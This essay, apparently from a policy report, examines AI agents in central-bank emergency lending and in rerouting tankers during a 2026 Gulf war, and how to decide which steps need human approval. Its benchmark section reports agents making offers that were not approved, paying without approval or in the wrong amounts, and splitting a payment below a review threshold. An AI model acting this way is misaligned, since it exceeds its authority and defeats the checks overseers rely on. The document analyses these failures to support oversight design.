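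Supporters of automatic lending can rightly point out that officials also misjudge solvency, especially overnight, and that refusing a solvent bank does harm too. But an official can at least refuse a plainly insolvent bank, whereas a trigger based on market stress would lend to it. A facility that also checked solvency would need someone to decide which prices to use in valuing the bank's assets.

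Banks and traders might also game the trigger. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that private firms can use AI to find ways around regulations. If the facility opens when a bank's share price falls 30% in a day, a trader who wants it to open can try to push the price down. Depositors who see the price approaching that level might rush to withdraw their money first, in case the loan is too small. A trigger based on actual withdrawals would be harder to fake, though a bank could still set it off by sending money to a related company. Keeping the trigger secret would make it harder to game, but depositors then couldn't rely on it.

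The hardest objection is that officials could avoid answering for the money. A legislature can question officials who approve a bad loan, but if a formula triggers $20 billion in lending, they can say that they followed the rule. Supporters can answer that officials chose the rule, and that a debate held in calm conditions may be better than a decision made at 7 p.m. during a run. Deposit insurance already commits public money in advance in much the same way. But every rule eventually has to be applied to a case that nobody foresaw. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI is least reliable in those cases, because each financial crisis differs from the ones in its training data. This counts heavily against their more ambitious version, in which AI chooses the response.

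The case for letting software lend is strongest when the facility is small. A central bank could let software lend overnight, up to a fixed limit, against government bonds it already holds as collateral, valued at market price less a haircut. The calculations are simple, the central bank would be unlikely to lose money, and the limit would cap the losses the loan could shift to others. People would then have until morning to decide on anything larger. They should first compare the withdrawals due at opening time with the collateral already at the central bank, then check when each transfer system closes. They can put off valuing doubtful loans until they know whether the collateral that is easy to value is enough.

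### What central banks have and what they are considering

Danielsson and Uthemann say that many financial authorities already use AI to monitor the financial system. The Bank of Korea runs its own AI platform on a domestic model. There is no public sign that any central bank lets AI approve emergency loans.

In March 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core financial decisions (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). It expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly, and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In April, the Bank said it was testing AI risks to the financial system (The Star, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026). The British government had not by then used its power to designate technology suppliers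 as critical to finance, which would bring them under closer oversight.

The Bank's tone had changed by June, when its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a conference of central bankers that central banks had to adapt quickly (*Agents of change*, 2026). She thought it unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything an agent does, according to a report carried by Euronext. The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could halt trading across a market if AI models went wrong, and arrangements for one bank to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. None of these measures would provide money to a bank in a run, and halting trading could make it harder for the bank to raise cash by selling bonds.

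In August, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund also warned about many firms relying on similar models, in *AI Is Transforming Finance. Can We Keep the Financial System Safe?* (International Banker, 2026). Gong expects AI agents in finance to work mostly under supervision and within tight limits in the near term.

In March 2026, Britain's banking supervisor proposed changes to its liquidity rules that draw on the bank failures of 2023. Banks would have to run tougher stress tests and be better prepared to borrow in a crisis, including by placing collateral at the Bank of England in advance. This proposal addresses what went wrong at SVB more directly than any other, and it does not involve AI.

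## Rerouting a tanker

A payment can become final in seconds, but a tanker sailing at 12.5 knots covers only 300 nautical miles a day. A shipping company that sends a tanker the wrong way therefore usually has days to notice and turn it round. But once the ship enters waters where it may come under attack, a missile could hit it before the company corrects the mistake.

### Who decides where a tanker goes

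The owner runs the ship and is responsible for its condition and crew. The charterer hires it, usually under a time charter or a voyage charter. Under a time charter, the charterer chooses the ports and pays a daily rate plus fuel, so a detour can cost it millions. Under a voyage charter, the charterer pays for carrying one cargo between agreed ports. The owner buys the fuel and normally bears the cost of a longer trip, which can also run to millions.

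Insurers can't order a ship anywhere, but they can charge an additional premium for entering a dangerous area or cancel the cover. Few owners would sail uninsured, and banks that lend against ships usually forbid it.

Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), no one, including the owner and the charterer, may stop a ship's master from taking a decision that the master considers "necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment", as quoted by shipinspection.eu. Britain put an earlier version of the rule into national law with *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997*.

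Some masters hesitate to use this power for fear of repercussions, according to *Guidance notes for videos* from the International Group of P&I Clubs, the mutual insurers that cover most shipowners' liabilities. *Who's in Command?*, published by the maritime safety charity CHIRP, includes a complaint that some charterparties for short European routes allow the removal of masters who disobey the charterer. That is one report from a different trade, but tanker masters also depend on the people whose orders they may have to refuse.

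The charterparty governs the commercial side. A ship carrying cargo must normally take the agreed or usual route. Leaving that route without a good reason is a deviation, and the owner may then lose the contract's limits on liability for the cargo. War-risk clauses make an exception, and the most widely used come from BIMCO, a shipping association that drafts standard contracts. Under BIMCO's *War Risks Clause for Time Chartering 2025 (CONWARTIME 2025)* (2025), a ship that changes its route in line with the clause has not deviated, and the charterer must cover the owner against resulting claims from those with an interest in the cargo.

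The clause also gives the charterer 72 hours to name a safe port if the owner refuses to deliver to a dangerous one and asks for an alternative. If the charterer doesn't name one in time, the owner can unload at any safe port, at the charterer's expense. A tanker covers 900 nautical miles in 72 hours, so if the charterer's staff or software miss the request, the owner may unload the cargo in another country.

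The master or the owner can usually invoke a war-risk clause, and BIMCO's forms require their "reasonable judgement", as The Swedish Club's *War Risks Clauses in Charter Parties* (2025) explains. The owners of the Triton Lark, a bulk carrier, sent it around Africa to avoid Somali pirates. In the resulting dispute, the English High Court held that an older version of the clause required evidence of a real likelihood of danger, though the chance could be below 50%. An owner who let software invoke the clause would probably have to show what information the software had used and why a reasonable owner would have reached the same conclusion.

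Small differences in wording can decide who pays. BIMCO's *War Risks Clause for Voyage Charter Parties 2025 (VOYWAR 2025)* (2025) covers war risks that are "actual, threatened or reported". SHELLTIME 4, a common contract for tankers, has a much narrower list that includes blockades, hostilities and civil war. A credible threat clearly falls under the first definition but may not fall under the second. The 2025 clauses are also better for charterers in several places than the 2013 versions, according to Cox's *BIMCO revises War Risks clauses for time and voyage charter parties* (2025). An AI agent that had learned the usual BIMCO wording could reroute a ship whose contract gave the owner no right to do so. In its guidance on the Gulf, BIMCO (2026) told owners and charterers to assess each contract on its own terms.

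### From signal to new course

Suppose an LR2 tanker, which carries roughly 90,000 tonnes of refined fuel, has loaded diesel at Fujairah, a United Arab Emirates port just outside the Strait of Hormuz. It is heading for Rotterdam through the Red Sea and the Suez Canal when a missile hits another tanker near the Red Sea's southern entrance. Sailing around Africa instead would add about 4,800 nautical miles.

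| Step | What happens | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A naval reporting center announces the attack | Nothing |
| New plan | Staff or software compare routes, fuel and arrival dates | A few hours of work |
| Consent | The owner and charterer agree who pays, and the insurers confirm the cover | Little, until one of them relies on the agreement |
| Order | The office sends the new route to the master, who accepts or refuses it | A second message |
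| Change of course | The ship turns south | Up to two days for every day sailed |
| Bookings | The office arranges extra fuel and a later berth, and gives up the canal booking | Cancellation fees, and perhaps a wait for a new slot |

Much of this work suits software. A program can compare the routes using distances, weather, fuel prices and port restrictions, and update the comparison whenever one of these changes. Getting the charterer's consent is harder, because the charterer may want the diesel in Rotterdam on time and dispute that the danger is serious enough to justify rerouting. If an AI agent books fuel in South Africa before the charterer has agreed, it creates a cost, and somebody then has an interest in justifying it.

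### Pricing sixteen extra days

At 12.5 knots, the extra 4,800 nautical miles take 16 days. If the ship burns 35 tonnes of fuel a day, the detour needs another 560 tonnes. Ship & Bunker's *Singapore VLSFO Prices Above $1,000/mt for the First Time Since March* (2026) gives an average price of $940.50 a tonne across 20 large ports on 3 November, so the extra fuel would cost about $527,000. A year earlier it would have cost about $270,000, at the quarterly average of $483 a tonne in Ship & Bunker's *Global 20 Ports Average Bunker Prices*.

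The ship's time usually costs more than the fuel. Scorpio Tankers, a large owner, reported LR2 rates of $181,000 a day during the war in the Gulf, according to a headline carried with gCaptain's *Supertanker Rates Plunge More Than 60% From Record Highs* (2026). Rates move so fast that the calculation needs a range:

| Value of the ship's time, per day | Full detour (16 days) | Turning back after four days (8 days lost) |
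|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $1.3 million | $0.7 million |
| $100,000 | $2.1 million | $1.1 million |
| $181,000 | $3.4 million | $1.7 million |

The detour also saves the canal toll and the extra insurance premium for the Red Sea. If those total $1 million, going around Africa costs $2.4 million more at the highest rate but only about $0.3 million more at the lowest. A recommendation based on last month's rates can therefore be badly wrong even if the route is sensible.

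If the Red Sea turns out to be safe four days into the detour, the ship has to sail four days back and loses about eight days in total, or possibly fewer if it can cut across to the original route. Turning back after t days adds 2t days to the voyage, and completing the detour adds 16, so after day eight the ship might as well carry on. Day eight is therefore the commitment step for the change of course, even though nothing visible happens that day.

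Waiting for a person to approve a detour loses no time before the two routes split, because the ship is on the right course either way. If approval takes 12 hours after that point, the ship loses at most a day. If the company notices a wrong detour after four days, the ship loses eight. Assuming the person checking catches every error, the 12-hour wait saves time on average if more than one in nine of the software's detours would be wrong. A company should therefore base the approval deadline on the ship's distance from the split, not on office hours.

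Under a voyage charter, the owner may be able to recover part of the cost as additional freight. VOYWAR 2025 introduced an "open book" method for calculating that freight when a ship has to reroute, according to BIMCO's *War Risks Clauses webinar recording* (2025). An owner who uses software to plan the detour should keep the software's cost calculations, since the charterer will want to see them.

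### What AI does on ships and in their offices

Almost all public information about AI agents in shipping comes from the companies that make or use them. The product closest to rerouting is Propel, which the software company ZeroNorth introduced in August 2026. According to MarineLink's *ZeroNorth Launches Agentic AI Solution for Maritime Operations* (2026), Propel generates a voyage plan, exchanges messages with the master, incorporates the master's comments and updates the plan, while a member of the operations staff stays involved. ZeroNorth's staff had used it for three months, and three customers (Cargill, Ultrabulk and CMB.TECH) were getting early access. The company intends later versions to act within limits that operators set.

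Propel does more than an assistant because it contacts the ship directly. Its handling of the master's comments matters most for safety. If the master writes that the new route would use slightly more fuel than planned, the agent can recalculate. If the master refuses the route because it is dangerous, the agent should stop and call a person. If it kept proposing small variations of the same route, it would put the kind of pressure on the master that SOLAS is meant to prevent.

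Veson Nautical, whose software many shipping companies use to manage contracts and voyages, launched eleven agent workflows in November 2026. The workflows evaluate business opportunities, process voyage updates and prepare claims. In The Shipping Tribune's *Veson Nautical Launches CoCaptain Agentic Workflows*, Veson's chief product officer says the workflows do preparatory work and leave commercial judgment and control to the customer's staff.

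The Japanese shipping company Mitsui O.S.K. Lines (MOL) uses AI one step earlier, to detect the signal. Its platform, built with IBM Japan, went live on 1 July 2026 and combines weather, ship and geopolitical data. A generative AI assistant flags risks to particular ships for the staff of MOL's safety center, who include experienced captains, according to MarineLink's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026).

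Ardmore Shipping uses AI on board its tankers to recommend small changes of speed or course, such as turning an hour earlier than the crew would have chosen. The officers decide whether to follow the recommendations. Ardmore's innovation director, Garry Noonan, writes in *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (Strong, 2026) that such technology usually fails because crews don't adopt it, and that officers have to believe a recommendation reflects real conditions. He credits weather routing, which also involves human meteorologists, with saving 1,289 tonnes of carbon dioxide across the fleet in 2025. That equals the emissions from about 410 tonnes of fuel, less than the 560 tonnes the LR2 in the example would burn on one detour. The everyday decisions that AI now influences are much smaller than the decision to reroute a ship.

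None of these companies reports that its AI changes a loaded tanker's destination by itself, though many in the industry expect software to do more. In a 2026 survey of maritime professionals by Thetius, a research firm, and Marcura, which sells AI software to shipping companies, some 72% said their organizations were using, piloting or planning AI that takes actions, but only 15% thought their governance was ready for it. These figures come from *Maritime Uses AI Every Day*, an article by Marcura in The Maritime Executive. Even if all of the 15% were also among the 72%, that leaves 57% of respondents whose organizations are using, piloting or planning such AI without governance they consider ready.

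The 72% combines survey respondents whose companies have a plan with those whose companies have a working system, so it doesn't show how much AI agents do at sea. Several respondents may also work for the same company. Marcura benefits if customers believe that their competitors are adopting agents and that they themselves need help with governance. It has less reason to exaggerate doubts about its product, such as the 80% of respondents who wanted a named person to answer for every commercial decision, no matter how good the software gets. In *From Advice to Action* (Yagnamurthy, 2026), a Marcura executive adds that 35% reported a formal AI policy and only 25% had one that people follow. About 47% would check much less, or stop checking, once an output had proved reliable. That is reasonable for fuel reports, but a system that has been right about hundreds of ordinary voyages may never have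 been tested on one during a war.

### The Hormuz crisis

The Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman, normally carries about a fifth of the world's seaborne oil. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the strait has been closed to most ordinary traffic since. The United States has also blockaded Iranian shipping since April, apart from a short break in the summer.

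Attacks on ships became more frequent in the autumn. The UK Maritime Trade Operations Centre, which collects reports from ships, recorded 31 attacks in and around the strait in October and about 19 in the first 18 days of November, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). It had recorded 53 in the previous seven months. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) counted at least 25 seafarers killed by the conflict in the region by 10 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran keeps firing on tankers for transiting Hormuz despite hopes of peace*. Four more ships were attacked later that month, as Iran extended its campaign to tugboats (Schuler, *Four More Ships Attacked as Iran Widens Hormuz Crackdown to Tugboats*, 2026).

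Owners kept sending tankers because it paid very well. *As Attacks Mount, Shipping Faces an Uncomfortable Question* (Morgan, 2026) reports that some earned more than $1 million a day for loading inside the Gulf. The benchmark rate for a supertanker from the Gulf of Oman to China reached a record on 8 October, then fell 64% by 13 November.

Tanker owners can reroute ships as quickly in response to news as to an attack. On 15 June, within hours of an interim peace agreement, two tankers bound for Africa made U-turns in the Indian Ocean and headed for Fujairah (gCaptain's *Oil Tankers U-Turn, Rush to Middle East Before Hormuz Reopening*, 2026). Their owners hoped to be among the first to load when the Strait of Hormuz reopened. According to Recamara's *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (2026), the ceasefire was faltering by 28 June. By 9 July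 the two sides were exchanging attacks again.

Those turns were less reckless than they may look, because Fujairah lies outside the strait. A ship can wait there and leave again, losing time and fuel. The decision to enter the strait, which is irreversible, was still to come. A company could let software decide whether to send a ship to Fujairah, under a cap on cost, and have people decide whether it enters the strait.

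But software could make the rush worse. About 60 empty supertankers were already waiting outside the strait that week, up from about three dozen earlier in June. At two million barrels each, they could carry 120 million barrels, or nearly a week of the Gulf's normal exports. The early arrivals might earn a premium, but each additional ship would lengthen the queue and push down the rate. If hundreds of owners used similar agents that read the same headline, most of their ships would arrive too late to profit. Banks face the same problem when identical systems all hold back their payments.

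### Did AI soften the shock?

Oil prices rose steeply in the spring, but the worst predictions did not come true. In an opinion piece, *The Cathedral, The Bazaar And The Hormuz Catastrophe That Never Came*, ship's captain and gCaptain writer John Konrad suggests that AI helped. He argues that thousands of small tanker owners used chatbots to do research that only large trading houses could previously afford. They could find unfamiliar cargoes and price untried routes in hours, so, he says, the oil trade adjusted faster than in earlier crises.

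The mechanism is plausible, but the article offers little evidence for it. Konrad first raises the idea as a "what if" and later states it as fact. The main example is an imagined analyst called Eleni, and the article doesn't compare owners who used AI with owners who didn't. Tanker owners rerouted ships without AI during the Suez crisis of 1956 and the tanker war of the 1980s.

Konrad accepts that other causes mattered, including emergency reserves, pipelines and weak demand. At the prewar rate of about 18 million barrels a day, the Gulf would have exported roughly 1.6 billion barrels of crude in the 90 days that the article covers. Governments released 400 million barrels from reserves, roughly a quarter of that, and pipelines that bypass the strait kept part of the rest flowing. AI might have helped owners find replacements for what remained, but so might high prices, which give everyone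 a reason to search harder.

The claim is one experienced captain's opinion until somebody tests it fairly by comparing how long similar owners with and without AI took to find their next cargo after 28 February. Even if it is right, it supports using AI to help with research rather than to make decisions. Konrad says owners who asked a chatbot to reroute their whole fleet laughed at the answers.

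### Where money stops being the measure

Suppose the owner of a supertanker worth $120 million can earn $1 million a day for ten days by loading inside the Gulf. Even without insurance, the voyage is profitable on average unless the chance of losing the ship is above about 8%. If each crossing carries a 1.2% risk of attack, the risk for entering and leaving is about 2.4%, and most ships that are hit don't sink. Sending the ship would therefore maximize expected earnings, and a system designed to do that would send it.

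The calculation leaves out most of what could go wrong. The owner collects the $10 million, while the crew, usually more than 20 people, risk their lives. Many seafarers' union agreements let crew members refuse to enter a designated war zone and raise the pay of those who agree, so a route through one also needs the crew's consent, which no route planner can give for them.

The sea is also at risk, because a loaded supertanker holds about two million barrels of oil. In October, oil from a tanker leaked onto beaches in the United Arab Emirates, and three emirates closed parts of their coasts. Morgan reports that international agencies identified the ship as the Gem No.2, whose 22 crew members were rescued after a suspected drone strike about two weeks earlier. Paying to clean a beach may not restore the wildlife there.

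Losing insurance changes even the financial part. On 2 March, war-risk insurers cancelled cover across the Gulf within hours of a strike on an American-flagged tanker in a Bahrain shipyard that killed a worker, according to Konrad. The mutual clubs that insure owners against claims for pollution and injury also withdrew cover. An agent that had checked the policy the day before would not have known that the cover was gone. A spill that an insurer would have paid for on 1 March could have bankrupted a small owner on 3 March, leaving the victims with nobody to collect from.

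Cover later became available again, but it was expensive. Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway backed a $40 billion American reinsurance facility, yet premiums were still near record highs in late June, as Recamara reported. In July the cost rose again and fewer owners asked for quotes (gCaptain's *Hormuz War-Risk Cover Climbs as Shipowners Pull Back*, 2026). By mid-October insurers faced a second ship reported as a total loss (Sellers, *Hormuz sinking hands marine war underwriters another total loss as attacks surge*, 2026). Insurance costs also rose for tankers avoiding the strait. In September, the cost of insuring a tanker that loaded at Saudi Arabia's main Red Sea port tripled within weeks (Saul, *Saudi Oil Export Strategy Hits New Hurdle*, 2026).

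For a voyage like this one, the commitment step is entering the danger area, because a ship that turns back halfway has to leave through the same waters. Until the ship enters, a person can weigh the money against the danger, and the master can refuse. After that, the company depends largely on the crew's skill and on luck.

### False and missing positions

A route planner needs the ship's position, which may be false in a war zone. A satellite navigation receiver works out its position by timing very weak signals from several satellites. A jammer blocks those signals with noise, so the receiver loses its position. A spoofer sends imitation signals that make the receiver show a wrong position without warning.

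The error then spreads through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their position by radio. AIS normally takes the position from the ship's satellite receiver. Tracking companies collect the broadcasts and sell them to owners, charterers and insurers. If an AI agent finds that the ship's own report agrees with two commercial tracking services, all three may be based on the same false reading.

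Ordinary software can catch crude fakes, such as a tanker that seems to move 60 nautical miles in ten minutes, which would require a speed of 360 knots. A slow drift is much harder to detect because no single report looks strange. If a spoofer makes the apparent position drift at one knot, the error reaches a nautical mile after an hour. Tankers using the route along Oman often sail about a mile from the coast, so an error of that size could put one aground.

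The remedy is a measurement that doesn't rely on satellites, such as the radar distance to a headland, the depth of the water or the bearing of a lighthouse. In gCaptain's *No Lights, No Radio* (2026), a tanker captain who had made repeated crossings described navigating this way. The ship sailed without navigation lights or phones and with only one radar, and the crew steered by the coast and its lighthouses. AI in an office could hardly have helped during such a crossing, because a ship that keeps radio silence sends it no data. Aids that don't rely on satellites can also be lost. In November, Iran struck an Omani island in the strait where radar equipment is installed.

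Missing positions can mislead an AI system as badly as false ones. Many tankers switch off AIS before crossing the strait. Morgan cites a count of four transits on 18 October, against about 85 a day before the war. *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a daily status page from the tracking company Windward, listed six on 17 September, all by ships with AIS on. Yet Gulf oil exports were close to their pre-war level by the end of September, and the US military said it had helped thousands of ships through the strait in recent months. These counts must have missed most of the traffic.

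This makes any simple estimate of the danger unreliable. If four ships a day had crossed throughout October, the month's 31 attacks would mean a 25% risk per crossing. With 85 a day, the risk would be 1.2%, the figure used in the supertanker example. No operator would send a ship at the higher risk, but many would at the lower one. The true risk is probably nearer 1.2%, though some of the attacks hit ships that were not crossing. An agent that divided one public number by another would not reveal the twentyfold uncertainty, and an operator prone to automation bias might not ask about it.

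When several ships need attention at once, a person should start with the one that will reach a danger area first, even if another ship has more money at stake. Correcting a detour around Africa that costs $100,000 too much, for example, can wait until the next morning. A ship 150 nautical miles from the danger area will reach it in 12 hours at 12.5 knots. In that time, the person should ask the master whether the crew are willing to go and whether the ship's position agrees with radar and landmarks, then get the insurer's written confirmation that the cover is valid that day. If any answer is missing, the ship should wait outside the area.

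## Choosing which steps need a person's approval

A firm that never makes its AI stop for approval will eventually face an error nobody can reverse, but stopping before every step loses most of the time the firm hoped to save. Official guidance mostly lists the kinds of action that should require approval. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments, and unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The American bank regulator OCC (2026) tells its examiners to focus on consequences rather than sophistication, because a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts documents.

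These are sensible starting points, but they don't set the payment size above which a check is worthwhile. They can also miss dangers that look ordinary, such as a tanker keeping to its usual short route through a war zone.

### From a list of steps to a gate

A firm can work out where to put an approval gate in six steps, shown here for a suspended $8,000 credit line:

1. List the steps of the action, including minor ones such as sending an email. The system collects records, estimates the risk, raises the limit and tells the customer, who then draws the money.
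2. Find the commitment step. Here it is the drawing, which the customer controls.
3. Estimate the loss that would remain after every attempt to recover it. A lender that collects nothing from thieves should count the full $8,000.
4. Estimate how often the AI is wrong in cases like this one.
5. Price the delay, starting from the deadline of whoever is waiting.
6. If a review is worth its cost, put the gate just before the commitment step, or before the last step the firm controls. The lender should check before it raises the limit, or hold the first large drawing.

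The second step is easy to get wrong because a commitment can look like routine correspondence. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents work simulated days in ordinary office jobs. In one task, the agent was a television programming director dealing with a displaced show. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra updated the schedule, but in two of three runs it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot that the sales manager had not approved. In one of those runs, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had received it. Requiring approval only for schedule changes would not have prevented the unapproved offers.

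*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for this step. Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes, mainly by reversibility. They count releasing a wire transfer as irreversible, a trade within a cancellation window as partially reversible, and a message to a customer as hard to reverse.

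### When a review pays

Suppose an AI system's next action has a probability p of being wrong, and a wrong action causes an unrecoverable loss L. Without review, the firm loses p × L on average. A reviewer who catches a share q of the wrong actions saves an average of p × q × L.

Every review costs c in the reviewer's time and w in waiting, whether or not the action was wrong. The reviewer will also block some right actions by mistake. If this happens to a share f of them, and a right action is worth B, the mistakes cost (1 − p) × f × B on average. A review therefore pays when

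p × q × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × B

For the $8,000 credit line, suppose that 1% of restorations are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those. Each review costs $5 in staff time and $2 in waiting, and the reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good restorations, each worth $40. On average, a review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $8,000 = $48 and costs $5 + $2 + 0.99 × 0.05 × $40, or about $9, so it is well worth doing. If only $500 were at risk, a review would save $3, less than the $5 in staff time.

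With the other figures unchanged, the smallest loss that justifies a review depends heavily on p and q:

| Chance that the action is wrong (p) | Reviewer catches 60% of errors | Reviewer catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| 1% | $1,500 | $4,500 |
| 10% | $150 | $440 |

The rule compares acting after a review with acting without one, but the firm may have a better option than either. At a 1% risk, restoring the full $8,000 loses the lender about $40 on average without a review and about $1 with one. The review makes the action much less harmful, but refusing is still slightly better, which agrees with the 0.5% cut-off for lending that much. Restoring $500 without a review is better still, earning about $25 on average if a good $500 restoration is worth $30.

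Adding approval steps can also make existing reviews less effective. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse work when approval requests come too often or under time pressure. Suppose a lender reviews 100 restorations of $8,000 a day and considers adding 200 of $2,000. By the formula, each extra review gains $3, or $600 a day in total. But if the heavier workload cuts the share of errors caught from 60% to 50%, each extra review gains only $1, and each of the original 100 gains $8 less than before. The lender ends up $600 a day worse off than if it had not added the reviews.

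*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends a maximum workload per reviewer. When requests exceed that limit, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. A textbook, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), similarly treats the problem as deciding where to require human approval rather than how much to spend on governance.

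### Payments, bank cash, emergency loans and tankers

Most payments are small and correct, so reviewing them all would cost more than it saved. But a large first payment to a new account can justify a phone call. If 1 in 200 such payments were fraudulent and a call exposed four in five of those frauds, a few minutes on the phone would save an average of £72 on an £18,000 payment.

When a bank manages its cash during the day, waiting for approval is often the biggest cost. Sending ordinary payments in the wrong order usually costs only a few hours' borrowing, so a review is worthwhile mainly when the whole payment could be lost, as with one far outside a client's normal pattern.

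An emergency loan may put billions at stake, so the reviewers' salaries hardly matter. But delay can cause as large a loss as a bad loan, since the bank may fail while officials deliberate. A small overnight loan against government bonds puts so little at risk that a review might cost more than it saves.

A decision about a tanker's detour can wait without loss until the two routes split, and an hour of a manager's time costs far less than the detour, which costs over $1 million. A review before that point is therefore worthwhile even if the software is rarely wrong. The formula can't determine whether the ship should enter a danger area, where the crew's lives are at stake.

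### How often AI agents get such tasks wrong

A lender can estimate p for a scoring model from thousands of past loans. For AI agents that carry out longer tasks, the best public evidence comes from simulated workplaces. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four recent models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks, including loan payoffs, refunds and supplier payments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer service in shops, travel and insurance, and on staff support at an online bank and a consulting firm. Both studies repeated every task, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time.

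| Test | Tasks | Best model on a single run | Success on a single run | Tasks that model completed in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rupawalla, one instruction | 25 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 55% | 32% (8 runs) |
| Rupawalla, with a simulated colleague | 25 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 8% (8 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | 507 | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Barres and colleagues | 100 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50% (3 runs) |

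Rupawalla concludes that nobody should yet use agents unsupervised for financial work. The lowest single-run result in that study was 34%, and some models had no task that they completed in all eight runs.

The gap between the last two columns shows that Claude Opus 5 is highly reliable on some tasks and poor on others. If it had failed at random a third of the time, it would have completed 20 runs in a row on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 47.5%. A firm should therefore measure p separately for each kind of task and delegate the reliable kinds first.

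It also has to vary the details. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, from April 2026, tested agents on ten versions of each type of IT task, with different records and values. The paper reports that, across four models, agents using a set of ready-made tools handled at least one version of 33% to 55% of the types, but never all ten versions of any type.

Running a task several times and comparing the answers won't reveal an error that the AI makes every time. On one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the failures tended to recur.

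The failure rates are higher than the p in the formula because many failures are unfinished work, and a customer who waits for a refund loses much less than one whose money went to a stranger. In Rupawalla's single-instruction tasks, agents reached the right main decision 574 times but did not complete the required actions in 173 of those cases. In Li and colleagues' tests, a wrong change to the records was the main fault in only 2% of Claude Opus 5's failures, or less than 1% of all its runs. Those two percentages probably understate the harm, since nearly all its other failures involved mistakes with software tools, which can also leave wrong records.

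Hard tests also exaggerate how often agents fail at routine work. Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed during development. They also had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent did better than them on everything except discretion and fairness. A firm deciding whether to delegate should compare the agent's error rate, p, with that of the employees who do the job now.

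Discretion matters most for approval gates because it includes knowing what the agent may not decide, promise or share. When models reasoned for longer, they omitted required actions 30% less often but took forbidden actions only 10% less often. As models become more capable, unfinished work may therefore decline faster than unauthorized actions.

Rupawalla found direct evidence of that problem in nine tasks that required approval. Agents carried out the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval terms in 41 of them. In 31 of those they had no approval, and in the other ten they paid more or less than the approved amount. One model, Grok 4.7, had no violations in 67 attempts. A bank can't count on an agent to wait for approval just because it was told to, so software outside the model has to block unapproved payments.

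AI models also struggle with the bank's own rules. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) tested them on customer service at a simulated bank with 698 internal documents. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), leading models succeeded about 25% of the time on one try, and the best reached only about 40% when given the right documents in advance. Newer models would probably do better than these did in early 2026, but the results suggest that good document search alone won't fix the errors.

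None of these tests measures a bank's own p. Until the bank measures it, 10% seems a more prudent assumption for tasks with many steps than the 1% in the credit example. At 10%, a review is worth its cost once about $150 is at risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. However, an agent's record may no longer apply after an upgrade. Hsu and colleagues treat earlier test results as void after a model change that could alter the tested behavior.

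### Where the rule breaks

Tests can't measure very small probabilities. If an agent has made 1,000 test payments without an error, its true error rate could still be 0.3%, because an agent with that rate would have a clean record about 5% of the time. If a reviewer catches 60% of errors, reviewing a £50 million payment is worth £90,000 when p is 0.3% but nothing when p is zero, as the test results seem to show. For large losses, the firm should use the highest p that its tests can't rule out. Even that may be too low, since *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

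Average loss is also a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the firm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing £1 billion costs £1,000 on average, but the loss itself would make a bank with £500 million in capital insolvent. The bank should require a person's approval for any payment that could cause such a loss, whatever the formula gives.

A small error can do serious damage when an agent repeats it across many cases. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, the agent had to refund a merchant and collect two processing fees. All four models charged the fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts, and the merchant usually received $344.20 too little. Across 10,000 merchants, the same mistake could cost up to $3.4 million. The formula understates the value of the first few reviews, because a reviewer who catches the error in one case can prevent it in the rest. A bank should therefore have a person check perhaps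 the first 20 cases of any new task, even if each case is too small to justify a review on its own.

Some losses have no sensible price. If a shipping company put a figure on a sailor's life, the resulting decision would depend mainly on who chose the figure. It is better to require a person's approval for such decisions than to settle them by formula. But requiring approval isn't always the cautious choice, because wrongly blocking a payment can also do harm that money can't repair.

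An agent can also avoid review by splitting an action into smaller ones. If the lender reviews restorations above $1,500, a system that raises the limit sixteen times by $500 never triggers a review. An agent can do this without intending to deceive anyone. In a development run of Bank-World, a Gemini model assumed that a grader wanted to see two deposits, so it paid a $204 credit as $121 and $83, both of which would have fallen below a $200 threshold.

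The remedy is to apply the threshold to the total for each customer or recipient over a period. Hsu and colleagues describe a similar problem with teams of agents, where one retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. No agent can carry out the whole action alone, so the firm has to test the agents together.

### Acting in stages, cancelling and safe defaults

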